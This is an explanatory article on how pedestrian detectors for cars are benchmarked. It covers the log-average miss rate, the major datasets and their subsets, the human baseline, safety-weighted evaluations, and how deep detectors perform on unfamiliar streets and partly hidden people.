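A pedestrian detection benchmark is a set of street images in which human annotators have drawn a box around each person, and a set of rules for comparing a detector's boxes with theirs. Developers in the 2000s had no common rules, so their published error rates did not show whose system was better. Most researchers now report the same measure, the log-average miss rate, usually for daylight images and for people who are mostly in view.

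### Matching boxes to people

The usual rules come from Dollár and colleagues, who published them in 2009 and revised them in 2012. A detection can match an annotated person if the intersection over union of their boxes exceeds 0.5. The scoring program takes the detections in order of confidence and matches each one to the person it overlaps most. Each person can match only one detection. Any detection left over is a false positive, and any person left over is a miss. Two detections of one pedestrian therefore count as one match and one false positive.

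The overlap threshold of 0.5 is generous. A box of the right size still matches if it is off to one side by just under a third of its width. A box with the right centre and proportions can be up to 41% too tall or 29% too short. If a car estimated distance from box height alone, it could place someone 22 m away at anywhere from 16 to 31 m, and the benchmark would still count the detection as correct. Dollár and colleagues found that scores barely changed for thresholds below about 0.6 and got much worse above that.

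Some annotated people should not affect a detector's score. For example, annotators cannot separate the individuals in a dense crowd, and a researcher may want a score for fully visible people only. The program treats these annotations as ignore regions, where neither misses nor detections count. If the annotations were deleted instead, every correct detection of such a person would become a false positive. On the Caltech benchmark, the program always ignores crowds, doubtful figures, people under 20 pixels tall and anyone cut off by the edge of the image, including people so close that their feet are out of view.

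The EuroCity Persons benchmark also ignores people behind glass and people who are sitting or lying down, according to the rules published by TU Delft, the Dutch university that hosts it. Missing someone who has fallen in the road therefore does not lower a detector's score.

### The log-average miss rate

At any confidence threshold, a detector has two error rates:

- miss rate = missed people / all annotated people
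- false positives per image = false positives / number of images

Lowering a detector's confidence threshold reduces its miss rate but increases false detections. Plotting miss rate against false detections at every threshold gives a curve, and a better detector has a lower curve.

Many other benchmarks use precision, the share of detections that are correct, instead of false positives per image. Precision depends on how crowded the street is. A detector that produces one false box per image has a precision of 50% if it also finds one person per image and 90% if it finds nine. Dollár and colleagues preferred false positives per image because the limit on how many are acceptable in a car doesn't depend on the number of pedestrians around.

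To reduce the curve to one number, they take the miss rate at nine levels of false positives per image and calculate the geometric mean:

log-average miss rate = exp( (1/9) × Σ ln *m*(*fᵢ*) )

Here *m*(*f*) is the miss rate at *f* false positives per image, and the nine levels are 0.01, 0.018, 0.032, 0.056, 0.1, 0.18, 0.32, 0.56 and 1. Each level is about 1.8 times the previous one. If a detector never produces enough false positives to reach a level, the program uses the detector's lowest miss rate for that level.

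In a simplified example with three levels, the miss rates are 40%, 20% and 10%. Their product is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.008, and the cube root of that is 0.2. The score is therefore 20%, compared with an ordinary average of 23.3%. Because the score is a geometric mean, halving any one of the miss rates lowers it by the same amount. Cutting the 40% to 20% or the 10% to 5% lowers the score to 15.9%, but the detector finds 20 more people in every hundred with the first change and only five more with the second.

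The curves are fairly straight when both axes are logarithmic, so the score is usually close to the miss rate at the middle level, 0.1 false positives per image. It is more stable than that single value because it uses miss rates from across the whole range.

Even the strictest level, 0.01 false positives per image, is lax for a car, because at 30 images a second it means a false box every 3.3 seconds on average. Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, extended the range down to 0.0001. This raised the log-average miss rate of Checkerboards, a boosted detector that was then the best on the Caltech benchmark, from 18.5% to 33.2%. But the Caltech test set has only 4,024 images, so 0.0001 false positives per image amounts to less than half a box across the whole set. Measuring rates that low would require a much larger test set.

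### Scoring windows and scoring images

Before 2009, most researchers tested the classifier without the rest of the detector. They followed Dalal and Triggs, who cut out windows centred on pedestrians, cut out others from photographs without people, and counted how many of each the classifier got wrong. Researchers assumed that a classifier that did better on windows would also do better on whole images.

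Dollár and colleagues tested this assumption on the INRIA photographs, using the same pedestrians in their original surroundings, and found only a weak correlation between results on windows and on whole images. Of the ten detectors in their 2012 comparison, integral channel features ranked fifth on windows and first on whole images, where its log-average miss rate was 22%. A detector by Lin and Davis, which matched templates of body parts, dropped from third to ninth, with a log-average miss rate of 80% on whole images. At very roughly one false positive per image, the HOG detector missed about 11% of people in the window test and 21% on whole images.

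The difference has several causes. In a window test, the pedestrian is always centred and at the right size, while a detector scanning an image may try only windows slightly to one side of the pedestrian. The windows without pedestrians come from images without people, so the test never includes a window that shows just a leg, or half of each of two people. The test also leaves out non-maximum suppression, which can delete a correct box or fail to delete a duplicate.

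Some classifiers also learned to use slight differences at the windows' borders to tell which ones contained people. These differences can arise when a researcher cuts out the windows with people by a different procedure from the others. Dollár and colleagues found this fault in two published detectors, and the groups that built them acknowledged it. On whole images, at one false positive per image, one of the two missed 85% of people before correction and 50% after. Full-image scoring has been the standard ever since.

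### The main datasets

Four datasets recorded from vehicles have dominated this research.

| Dataset | Place | Lighting | Annotated images | Image size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech (2009) | Los Angeles area | Day | 250,000 | 640 × 480 |
| KITTI (2012) | Karlsruhe, Germany | Day | About 15,000 | About 1,240 × 375 |
| CityPersons (2017) | 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries | Day | About 5,000 | 2,048 × 1,024 |
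| EuroCity Persons (2018) | 31 cities in 12 European countries | Day and night | 47,300 | 1,920 × 1,024 |

The Caltech images come from about ten hours of video. The driver was told to drive normally through neighbourhoods with many pedestrians, such as Hollywood and Santa Monica. Annotators spent about 400 hours on the boxes, drawing them in a fraction of the images, and software filled in the boxes for the images in between. The 350,000 boxes show only about 2,300 different people, because each person stays in view for about five seconds. Tests use one image in 30, so the 4,024 test images represent 67 minutes of driving.

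KITTI covers cars and cyclists as well as pedestrians. It ranks detectors by average precision, which summarises a curve of precision against the share of people found, so its scores are not comparable with log-average miss rates.

CityPersons and EuroCity Persons have fewer images than Caltech but much more variety. In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) counted 19,238 different people in the CityPersons training images and 1,273 in Caltech's. Their streets are also busier, with 6.5 people per image in CityPersons and 9.2 in the daytime part of EuroCity Persons.

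CityPersons and EuroCity Persons withhold their test annotations and score submissions on their own servers, which makes it harder to tune a detector to the test images. Caltech did the same at first but had released its test annotations by 2012. Instead of submitting to a server, researchers often test on the public validation images. CityPersons has only 500 of these, so the miss rate at the strictest of the nine levels, 0.01 false positives per image, depends on just five false boxes.

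Only EuroCity Persons includes night images, and researchers often leave them out. Hasan and colleagues used only the daytime images, as did Khan, Nawaz and Dengel (2023) in *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving*. The best-known scores therefore measure how well detectors work in daylight, when 20% of US pedestrian deaths occur.

### The reasonable subset

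Headline scores cover only some of the annotated people. On Caltech and CityPersons, the reasonable subset consists of pedestrians who meet two conditions:

- their full height, including any hidden part, is at least 50 pixels
- at least 65% of their area is visible

All other pedestrians become ignore regions. For EuroCity Persons, Khan and colleagues list looser limits of 40 pixels and 60%, so "reasonable" scores on different datasets do not cover the same kind of pedestrian.

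Dollár and colleagues introduced the reasonable subset in 2012 because no detector did well on the full Caltech test set. The best log-average miss rate was 83% for all annotated pedestrians and 51% for the reasonable subset. Among unobstructed people, it was 22% for those at least 80 pixels tall and 77% for those between 30 and 80 pixels. Detectors have improved much since then, but the choice of subset still greatly affects the score.

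The median pedestrian in the Caltech data is 48 pixels tall, so the 50-pixel height limit alone excludes more than half of them. With that camera, a person 50 pixels tall is 36 m away, and a car travelling at 80 km/h must detect them by that distance for the detection to be useful. A faster car must detect people farther away, and the subset leaves those people out. The visibility limit excludes anyone who is still mostly hidden behind a parked car. Over 70% of the pedestrians in the Caltech video are at least partly hidden at some point, usually from the feet up.

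### The human baseline

By 2015 the best scores on Caltech had fallen below 20%. To find out how much room for improvement remained, Zhang and colleagues asked experts in the field to find the pedestrians in the test images. The experts saw single images in random order, so like most detectors they could not use movement. They marked each person with a line from the top of the head to a point between the feet, and a program turned the line into a box. Two annotators both marked about a tenth of the images, and their results differed by one box.

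The experts did far better than any detector. With the threshold set to find about 95% of pedestrians, the best detectors made ten times as many errors as the experts.

Zhang and colleagues then sorted the 402 false positives and 148 misses that Checkerboards produced at 0.1 false positives per image. The most common false positives were background objects, mainly upright structures, leaves and traffic lights. Many others were second boxes on a person the detector had already found. Most of the missed people were small or partly hidden. Small figures also tend to be blurred and low in contrast, but neither blur nor contrast was related to the detector's confidence when measured separately, so the researchers attributed the misses of small figures to their low pixel count. The images were taken in daylight, and contrast may matter more at night.

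Part of the measured error came from the annotations. People bob up and down as they walk, but the software that filled in the Caltech boxes moved the boxes smoothly, so many sat slightly too high or too low. Some annotations were missing, and others marked things that were not people. Zhang and colleagues re-annotated the test images. Scoring one detector against the new boxes improved its result from 19.2% to 17.2%, and retraining it on better annotations improved it further to 13.0%.

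On the corrected annotations, the human score is 0.88%. Khan and colleagues reported 0.87% for their detector in 2023 and described it as the first to beat the human baseline. Several things make this less impressive than it sounds:

- **The gap is tiny.** Zhang and colleagues' count of 148 misses, at a miss rate of somewhat under 20%, suggests that the reasonable subset has on the order of a thousand annotated figures. One figure is then about 0.1% of the total, ten times the gap between the detector and the experts.
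- **The annotations favour the experts.** Zhang and colleagues reused some of the experts' boxes in the corrected annotations when they needed no change. The true human error is therefore probably higher than 0.88%, which makes the baseline harder to beat but also less meaningful.
- **The detector had practised on Caltech.** It had learned from other images in the same dataset, with the same camera and in the same city.

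When Khan and colleagues trained the same design on CityPersons and tested it on Caltech, it scored 11.7%. An older general-purpose detector, which had done worse than theirs after training on Caltech, did better this time, with 8.8%. Hasan and colleagues had already found this pattern. Among detectors trained and tested on Caltech, a specialised pedestrian detector did better than the general-purpose one, scoring 4.1% against 6.2%. After training on CityPersons it did worse, scoring 10.2% against 8.8%. A carmaker cannot train on every street where its cars will drive, so the results on unfamiliar images are more useful to it.

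The baseline is also an odd substitute for a driver. Drivers see movement, which helps them notice people, but they may be looking elsewhere. A detector that matches experts studying single daylight photographs is not necessarily as safe as an attentive driver, or safer than a distracted one.

### Dangerous and harmless misses

The log-average miss rate gives every person in the subset the same weight, so a missed pedestrian 12 m ahead in the road counts as much as one on a distant pavement. *Too Far to See?* (2017) presents a detector designed for distant pedestrians. On the Caltech dataset, the detector cut the log-average miss rate for distant people to 41.9%, from 60.5% for the best earlier method. Its overall score improved similarly because distant people make up most of the dataset.

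*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this matters for safety. The group included researchers at the carmaker Opel and the German Aerospace Center. The study dates from 2022 but appeared online in November 2025. It uses the CityPersons dataset, whose images are labelled pixel by pixel, so a program can work out what is hiding each person.

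#### Foreground and background

The study first separates people who are substantially hidden by objects, by other people or by both. It then divides those in clear view into foreground and background according to whether a car could still stop for them. For a car at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s), the stopping distance has four parts:

- 4 m travelled during a processing time of 0.4 seconds, rounded up
- 12 m of braking on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, rounded up
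- 2 m of safety margin
- 4 m from the rear axle, where the measurement starts, to the front of the car

The total is 22 m. At that distance, a person 1.7 m tall is about 190 pixels high in these images, so everyone in clear view who appears at least that high in the image counts as foreground.

A friction coefficient of 0.3 means a very slippery road. On a dry road, a car could stop from about 50 km/h in the remaining 18 m in front of it with the same margin, so the foreground class also suits ordinary town driving.

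If 190 pixels correspond to 22 m, the reasonable subset's lower limit of 50 pixels corresponds to about 84 m. On Caltech, the same limit corresponds to 36 m because the images are less sharp. The CityPersons validation images contain 348 foreground people and 1,269 background people, so a score that counts every person equally mostly measures how well a detector finds people in the background.

#### Ghost detections

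The study also divides false positives into three types. A scale error is centred on a real person but is the wrong size. A localisation error overlaps a real person, with an intersection over union of at least 0.25, but not well enough to match. All other false positives are ghost detections, which have no person near them. Feifel and colleagues argue that ghost detections disturb a vehicle most. They could make the car brake unnecessarily, while a second box on a real pedestrian may do little harm.

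Each of the four detector designs was trained 11 times, giving 44 detectors, because training the same design twice gives slightly different results. The table shows the log-average miss rate for each design, averaged over its 11 detectors. The last column uses the miss rate at nine levels of ghost detections per image, instead of nine levels of all false positives per image.

| Design | Reasonable subset | Foreground | Foreground, counting only ghosts |
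|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

All four designs did much better in the foreground than on the reasonable subset, as expected, since pedestrians there appear larger. The ranking also changed. In the foreground, FPN-ResNet-50 rose from last place to second, and MDLA-UP-34 fell from second place to last place when only ghosts counted.

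BGC-HRNet-w32 had the best average in every column, so ranking by the usual score still put the right detector first. The evidence for the changes in rank below it is mixed. In the ordinary foreground column, the 95% confidence intervals of FPN-ResNet-50 and MDLA-UP-34 overlap almost completely. In the last column they only touch, at 2.5%, so that difference is probably real, but it is just 0.9 percentage points, or about three of the 348 people.

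#### False alarms when the detector misses nobody nearby

A car runs its detector at one threshold rather than nine, so Feifel and colleagues found the highest threshold that gave each detector its lowest foreground miss rate, and counted the ghost detections at that threshold. At these thresholds, 37 of the 44 detectors found all 348 foreground people, and the other seven each missed one.

All 44 detectors produced many false alarms. The lowest rate was 0.48 ghosts per image, or about 14 a second at 30 images a second. It came from an FPN-ResNet-50 detector, the design with the worst score on the reasonable subset. The number of ghosts varied greatly even among detectors of the same design and had no clear relation to the log-average miss rate. That measure is an average over nine thresholds, so it gives little weight to the end of the curve where the last few nearby people are found.

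This is the study's strongest argument against the usual score, because a developer who chose a detector by that score would learn almost nothing about its false alarms at the safest setting. The thresholds themselves are less useful because the researchers chose them on the same 500 images they used to count the misses, so a detector at those thresholds may well miss people in new images. Even a detector that found all 348 people in a fresh test could have a true miss rate of up to about 0.9%, at 95% confidence.

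The foreground class also has gaps. It leaves out people who are largely hidden, however close they are, such as a child emerging from behind a parked car. It relies on height in pixels, so a 1.2 m tall child in full view counts as background until the child is about 15.5 m away. It treats someone walking into the road the same as someone standing still on the pavement at the same distance. Like the usual score, it uses only daylight images.

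### Scores that include time

A set of unrelated images cannot show how long a detector keeps missing the same person. Suppose one detector misses every pedestrian in one image out of five, at random, while another always finds four pedestrians out of five and never finds the fifth. Both have a miss rate of 20%. A tracker can fill the first detector's gaps, delaying the car's response by a fraction of a second at most, but with the second detector the car never brakes for one person in five.

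A score could instead give more weight to a miss when the car and the pedestrian might soon collide, given how each could move, and ignore gaps in detection that a tracker would fill. Two detectors with the same ordinary miss rate might then get quite different scores. Unlike a foreground class based on height, such a measure could distinguish a pedestrian walking into the road from one walking away from it. However, it would need video with known positions and speeds, and its results would depend on which movements the researchers consider possible.

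The log-average miss rate is also the same whether a detector takes 30 milliseconds or a full second per image, although a car at 40 km/h travels 11 m in that second. *Real-time Traffic Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2024) criticises the usual measure for ignoring computation time and proposes one that includes real-time requirements.

### The case for a common score

A simple score that everyone uses makes detectors easier to compare. Dollár and colleagues compared seven detectors in 2009. By July 2014, *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (2014) could rank more than 40 published methods on the same Caltech images by the same measure. Researchers could then look for what the better methods had in common, which they could not do when each group defined its own errors.

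Safety-weighted scores bring back some of that freedom. Feifel and colleagues had to assume a speed, a friction coefficient and a processing time, and they set six other limits by trial, such as how much of a person must be hidden to count as occluded. Another carmaker could defend different values and get a different ranking, and a developer could choose values that favor its own detector. Narrower classes also contain fewer people, so chance affects the results more.

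The log-average miss rate avoids most of these choices because it does not depend on any particular car. It is suitable for comparing detection methods and spotting large improvements, but much less suitable for choosing between two detectors whose scores differ by a percentage point, or for deciding whether either is good enough to control the brakes.

Researchers can keep the common score and still calculate more relevant ones. Dollár and colleagues published every detector's boxes along with their scoring program so that others could calculate new measures from the same results. If developers did the same, anyone could recalculate the miss rate for a different speed, road surface or distance. They could not calculate one for darkness without night images.

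## Deep detectors and the pedestrians they miss

Deep neural networks learn both their image measurements and the classifier that uses them from training images. They have cut the best log-average miss rate on the Caltech benchmark from over 18% in 2015 to under 1%, although corrected annotations account for part of the drop. They do much worse on streets unlike those in their training images and on people who are partly hidden, and they miss children more often than adults.

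### Feature maps

A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the values under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero:

output(*x*, *y*) = max(0, *b* + Σ *w*(*i*, *j*, *c*) × input(*x* + *i*, *y* + *j*, *c*))

For a 3×3 filter, the sum runs over nine positions and over every channel *c*, such as red, green and blue. The results form a feature map, which has high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The horizontal gradient in HOG is also a filter, but Dalal and Triggs chose its weights (−1, 0 and 1) by hand, whereas a network learns its weights in training.

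The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps, so it can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. After dozens of layers, a filter may respond to a whole leg or head. Between some layers the network halves the resolution, which saves computation and lets later filters cover more of the image. VGG-16, a network from 2014 that many early pedestrian detectors used, ends with 512 feature maps at one sixteenth of the image's resolution. A person 50 pixels tall and 20 wide covers an area only about three cells tall and one cell wide in these maps.

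Later designs address this loss of detail. Feature pyramid networks combine coarse maps with finer ones from earlier layers, and HRNet keeps a high-resolution map throughout. Using the same detector and training images, Hasan and colleagues measured a log-average miss rate on CityPersons of 12.8% with HRNet and 16.0% with the common ResNet-50. ResNeXt reached 12.9% without keeping a high-resolution map, so there are other ways to lower the miss rate.

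### Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector

Faster R-CNN, which Shaoqing Ren and others published in 2015, first finds regions that might contain an object and then examines each region with a second classifier. Zhang, Lin and colleagues adapted it to pedestrians in *Is Faster R-CNN Doing Well for Pedestrian Detection?* (2016). They enlarged each Caltech image to 960 by 720 pixels, which gave a final feature map of 60 by 45 cells.

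The first stage, the region proposal network, considers nine reference boxes, or anchors, at every cell. The anchors range from 40 to about 326 pixels in height, and their width is 0.41 times their height, the average for pedestrians. That makes 24,300 anchors per image. For each one, the network outputs the probability *p* that it contains a person and four numbers that correct its position and size:

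- *tₓ* = (*x* − *xₐ*)/*wₐ* and *t_y* = (*y* − *yₐ*)/*hₐ*
- *t_w* = ln(*w*/*wₐ*) and *t_h* = ln(*h*/*hₐ*)

Here *x*, *y*, *w* and *h* are the centre coordinates, width and height of the corrected box, and the subscript *a* marks the anchor's values. If an anchor is 36 pixels wide and 88 tall, and the person is 100 pixels tall and centred 4 pixels further right, the correct values are *tₓ* = 0.11 and *t_h* = 0.13. Non-maximum suppression then removes near-duplicates, and the 100 best proposals go to the second stage.

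That stage takes the part of the feature map under each proposal, divides it into 7×7 bins and keeps the highest value in each bin. Every proposal, whatever its size, becomes 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers. Further layers turn these into a final score and a second box correction.

Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For the proposal network it is

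*L* = (1/*N*) Σ *C*(*pᵢ*) + *λ*(1/*M*) Σ *pᵢ*\* *S*(*tᵢ* − *tᵢ*\*)

In the first term, *C* is −ln *pᵢ* if anchor *i* contains a person and −ln(1 − *pᵢ*) if it does not, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. In the second, *tᵢ*\* holds the correct box values, and *pᵢ*\* is 1 for anchors on a person and 0 for the rest, because background has no correct box. *S* adds up the errors in the four values. It squares and halves small errors but grows linearly for large ones, so that a few bad boxes don't dominate the sum. *N* and *M* turn the sums into averages, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms.

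Zhang, Lin and colleagues counted an anchor as containing a person if its intersection over union with the person's box exceeded 0.5. Each training step used 120 anchors chosen at random from one image, with five background anchors for each one on a person. The second stage's loss has the same form as the first's. *Person Search via A Mask-Guided Two-Stream CNN Model* (2018) describes a similar pedestrian detector whose feature layers and two stages are trained together.

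Cascade R-CNN extends this design by chaining several second stages. Each stage starts from the boxes that the previous one corrected and trains with a stricter overlap requirement, so the boxes become more accurate and the detector rejects more false positives.

### Why the second stage failed on small pedestrians

Faster R-CNN was among the best general object detectors in 2015 but did poorly on pedestrian benchmarks. The leading pedestrian detectors were hybrids, in which a boosted detector of the older kind proposed regions and a network classified them. To find out why Faster R-CNN did poorly, Zhang, Lin and colleagues kept the same proposal network and changed what came after it. The table gives log-average miss rates on Caltech's original annotations. Cell size is the width and height, in image pixels, that one cell of the feature map represents.

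| Second stage | Cell size | Log-average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.9% |
| Standard network | 16 pixels | 20.2% |
| Standard network | 8 pixels | 16.2% |
| Standard network, trained on hard examples | 8 pixels | 14.3% |
| Boosted forest | 8 pixels | 13.7% |
| Boosted forest, two finer layers combined | 4 pixels | 9.6% |

The standard second stage made the detector worse than the proposal network alone, partly because of low resolution. A 50-pixel pedestrian is 75 pixels tall in the enlarged image and covers about five feature-map cells by two. Stretching these cells to 7×7 bins repeats values in neighbouring bins without adding information.

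The other reason was the choice of training examples. Most false positives were background objects that resemble people, and a random sample of anchors contains few of these. The boosted forest is a large set of decision trees trained with a variant of AdaBoost. In each of six rounds, the researchers added about 5,000 of its worst mistakes to the training set. Dalal and Triggs had used the same method in 2005.

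The forest contributed little, since the standard network came within 0.6 percentage points of it when trained on the same hard examples. The 2016 detector also took half a second per image. Later networks dropped the forest but kept the fine feature maps and the emphasis on hard examples.

Its boxes were still imprecise. When a match required an intersection over union of 0.7 instead of 0.5, its miss rate rose from 9.6% to 23.5%. The miss rate of the best earlier hybrid rose from 11.7% to 38.1%.

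### CSP and YOLO, single-stage detectors

A single-stage detector predicts boxes directly from the feature maps, without proposals. CSP, short for Center and Scale Prediction, which Wei Liu and others published in 2019, also does without anchors. It combines feature maps from several depths into one at a quarter of the image's resolution. A CityPersons image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels becomes 512 by 256 cells, or 131,072 in all. For each cell, the network outputs

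- the probability that the centre of a person lies in it
- the logarithm of that person's height in pixels
- the exact position of the centre within the cell.

Suppose the cell in column 103 has a probability of 0.8, a height value of 4.8 and a horizontal offset of 0.25. The person's centre is then 103.25 × 4 = 413 pixels from the left edge. The box is e^4.8 ≈ 122 pixels high and 0.41 times as wide, or about 50 pixels. The detector builds such a box for every cell above the confidence threshold, then applies non-maximum suppression.

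Almost all of the 131,072 cells are background. An ordinary loss would add up so many tiny errors from easy cells that they could outweigh the few important ones. CSP therefore uses a version of the focal loss:

centre loss = −(1/*K*) Σ *α* (1 − *q*)² ln *q*

where *K* is the number of people and *q* the probability that the network gives to the right answer. The factor *α* reduces the penalty for cells close to a true centre, since a box placed there is nearly right. If the network gives a background cell a 10% chance of being a centre, *q* is 0.9 and the cell costs about 0.001. If it gives a lamp post a 90% chance, *q* is 0.1 and the cost is 1.9, about 1,800 times as much. Without the factor (1 − *q*)², the ratio would be only 22. The network thus concentrates on hard examples without separate rounds of training. The full loss adds the errors in height and offset, measured only at true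 centres.

YOLO, a family of general-purpose detectors, also predicts boxes and scores in one pass and can process video in real time. Its standard versions are trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object, one of which is "person".

### Transformers and vision-language training

A convolution combines only neighbouring cells. A transformer lets each cell draw on distant ones through a calculation called attention. Every cell produces three lists of numbers: a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v**. The new content of cell *i* is

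Σ *aᵢⱼ* **v***ⱼ*, where *aᵢⱼ* is proportional to exp(**q***ᵢ* · **k***ⱼ* / √*d*)

The weights *aᵢⱼ* add up to 1, and *d* is the length of the lists. In this way, a head visible above a parked car can raise the score of feet visible below it.

One way to use attention is to replace only the layers that compute the features. In *Pedestrian Detection: Domain Generalization, CNNs, Transformers and Beyond*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022) replaced HRNet in Cascade R-CNN with a Swin transformer, which restricts attention to small windows. The log-average miss rate fell from 11.2% to 9.2% on CityPersons and from 6.9% to 4.5% on daytime EuroCity Persons.

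DETR-type detectors also change the output. They have a fixed number of slots, and each slot returns either one box or nothing. Training matches each annotated person to exactly one slot, choosing the matches with the lowest total error, and penalises any other slot that reports the same person. The network learns not to produce duplicates, so it does not need non-maximum suppression. The review by Zhang, Shi and colleagues lists Deformable DETR, which improves detection of small and closely spaced objects, and RT-DETR, which runs in real time.

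Vision-language models learn from images paired with text to turn a picture and a matching description into similar lists of numbers. The same review describes VLPD, a pedestrian detector that uses such a model to learn about the surroundings of people in crowded scenes.

### Benchmark scores since 2016

The table shows log-average miss rates on the "reasonable" subset, which leaves out small and heavily occluded people. The Caltech scores use the corrected annotations, and the CityPersons scores come from the validation images.

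| Detector | Year | Caltech | CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal network with boosted forest | 2016 | 7.3% | – |
| Faster R-CNN adapted to pedestrians | 2017 | 8.7% | 15.4% |
| ALFNet | 2018 | 6.1% | 12.0% |
| CSP | 2019 | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| BGCNet | 2020 | 4.1% | 8.8% |
| CSP with HRNet and extra training data | 2022 | 2.4% | 7.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN with extra training data | 2022 | 1.7% | 7.5% |
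| Khan and colleagues' detector | 2023 | 0.87% | – |

The two detectors from 2022 had the advantage of training on tens of thousands of additional images. Results on withheld test images show similar progress, so researchers probably did not merely tune their detectors to the public images. On the EuroCity Persons server, the best score in Hasan and colleagues' 2022 comparison was 4.2%, against 10.1% for an early Faster R-CNN.

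Detectors have little room left to improve on Caltech, and two studies from 2025 focus on particular kinds of error. *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* (2025) adds steps to two-stage detectors to remove false boxes. It reports larger gains on CityPersons than on Caltech, and attributes the difference to the denser crowds in CityPersons. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues tested how posture affects eight detectors, including YOLOv12 (2025). They measured miss rates at fixed confidence thresholds, so their figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

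### Unfamiliar streets

Hasan and colleagues also used datasets other than Caltech and CityPersons in their tests on unfamiliar streets. The table gives the log-average miss rates of Cascade R-CNN with HRNet for different pairings of training and test images. CrowdHuman contains photographs of crowds from the web, and Wider Pedestrian contains street and surveillance images.

| Training images | Caltech | CityPersons | EuroCity Persons, day |
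|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 6.2% | 36.5% | – |
| CityPersons | 8.8% | 11.2% | 17.4% |
| EuroCity Persons | 8.1% | 10.9% | 6.9% |
| CrowdHuman | 3.4% | 15.1% | 17.9% |
| Wider Pedestrian, then EuroCity Persons | 2.5% | 9.7% | – |

The test most relevant to a carmaker is the one in which a detector trained on CityPersons was tested on EuroCity Persons. Both datasets show European cities from similar cameras, yet this detector's miss rate was two and a half times that of one trained on EuroCity Persons. Small pedestrians were the main problem. For those between 50 and 75 pixels tall, the miss rate was 40.5%, compared with 12.6% for the detector trained on EuroCity Persons.

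The best training images depended on the test set. On Caltech, training on the varied web photographs of CrowdHuman gave a much lower miss rate than training on European road scenes. On the more demanding CityPersons and EuroCity Persons, training on one and testing on the other worked better than training on CrowdHuman. The detector trained on Caltech, which shows few different people, did very badly on CityPersons. Training on both varied images and images similar to the test set gave the best results. The detector trained on Wider Pedestrian and then EuroCity Persons beat the one trained on CityPersons, although its own training included no CityPersons images. When CrowdHuman was included, training on all the images mixed together gave a miss rate of 10.9%, while training on the most general images first and road scenes last gave 9.7%.

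This recipe also worked for MobileNet, a network small enough for cheap hardware. It scored 12.0% on CityPersons after training on that dataset, 19.1% after training on EuroCity Persons alone and 11.4% after training on Wider Pedestrian first.

Hasan and colleagues blame poor transfer partly on design choices made for one benchmark, such as anchor sizes. They compared Faster R-CNN with and without the usual adaptations for pedestrians. After training on CityPersons, the adapted version did worse on Caltech, with 21.1% against 17.6%. After training on Caltech, it did better on CityPersons, with 46.9% against 52.4%, so the adaptations do not always hurt. Their comparison of CSP and Cascade R-CNN on EuroCity Persons is weak evidence about transfer, because CSP scored about 19% there even when trained on that dataset.

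The Swin transformer, though more powerful, was less reliable than HRNet on unfamiliar images. After training on CrowdHuman, Cascade R-CNN scored 10.1% on Caltech with Swin and 3.4% with HRNet (lower is better). Hasan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that transformers overfit more easily and that researchers had spent less time tuning them. Both explanations may no longer apply.

A carmaker that sells one model in many countries therefore needs test images from each market, since a detector that scores well in Germany may not do so even elsewhere in Europe. All three test sets come from Europe or Los Angeles, so they do not measure how much worse a detector would do in Lagos or Mumbai. Manufacturers' training images are far more varied than those in these public datasets, which should narrow the gap, but manufacturers seldom publish results.

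### Partly hidden people

Even the best daylight detectors often miss people who are heavily occluded by other people or objects, though slight occlusion makes little difference. Feifel and colleagues list published results on the CityPersons dataset for detectors including CSP and BGCNet, grouped by how much of the person is visible. CSP's log-average miss rate is 7.3% for people who are at least 90% visible, 10.4% for those between 65% and 90%, and 49.3% for those below 65%. BGCNet's rates for the same groups are 6.1%, 8.0% and 43.9%.

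The figures for heavy occlusion depend on how visible a person must be to count. Hasan and colleagues list 39.4% for CSP, ten points lower than the figure from Feifel and colleagues. Hasan and colleagues leave out people who are less than 20% visible, which probably explains the difference. More varied training data helps here too, lowering the heavy-occlusion score of CSP with HRNet from 36.7% to 26.9%, but that is still almost four times its score on the reasonable subset.

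The miss rate also depends on which part of the body is hidden. Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons whose annotations mark 17 points on the body and whether each is visible. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was 21 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, as happens behind a parked car. The increase was 12 points for shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 5 points for the eyes, ears and nose.

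The comparison probably overstates the importance of legs. Someone whose knee is behind a car usually has hidden ankles too, so the figure for each part includes the effect of the other hidden parts. But eyes and noses are often out of sight only because the person is facing away. A fairer test would hide equal areas of the same people.

### Why crowds lose people

In the CityPersons validation images, Feifel and colleagues counted 438 people hidden mainly by other people, 364 hidden mainly by objects and 130 hidden by both. Together, these groups make up over a third of the pedestrians counted. In a crowd, the network may find everyone, but non-maximum suppression may then delete some of the boxes.

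If two boxes of the same size and width *w* are side by side with a horizontal offset *s*, then

intersection over union = (*w* − *s*)/(*w* + *s*)

This exceeds the usual limit of 0.5 whenever the offset is less than a third of the width. A box around a person 1.7 m tall covers about 0.7 m across, so the detector reports two such people as one if their centres are less than 23 cm apart across the camera's view. Boxes of different sizes can also exceed the limit. If a child 1.4 m tall walks in line with an adult of 1.75 m, the child's box is 0.8 times as high and as wide as the adult's. If the child's box lies entirely inside the adult's, the overlap is 0.8² = 0.64, and the detector keeps only the box with the higher score.

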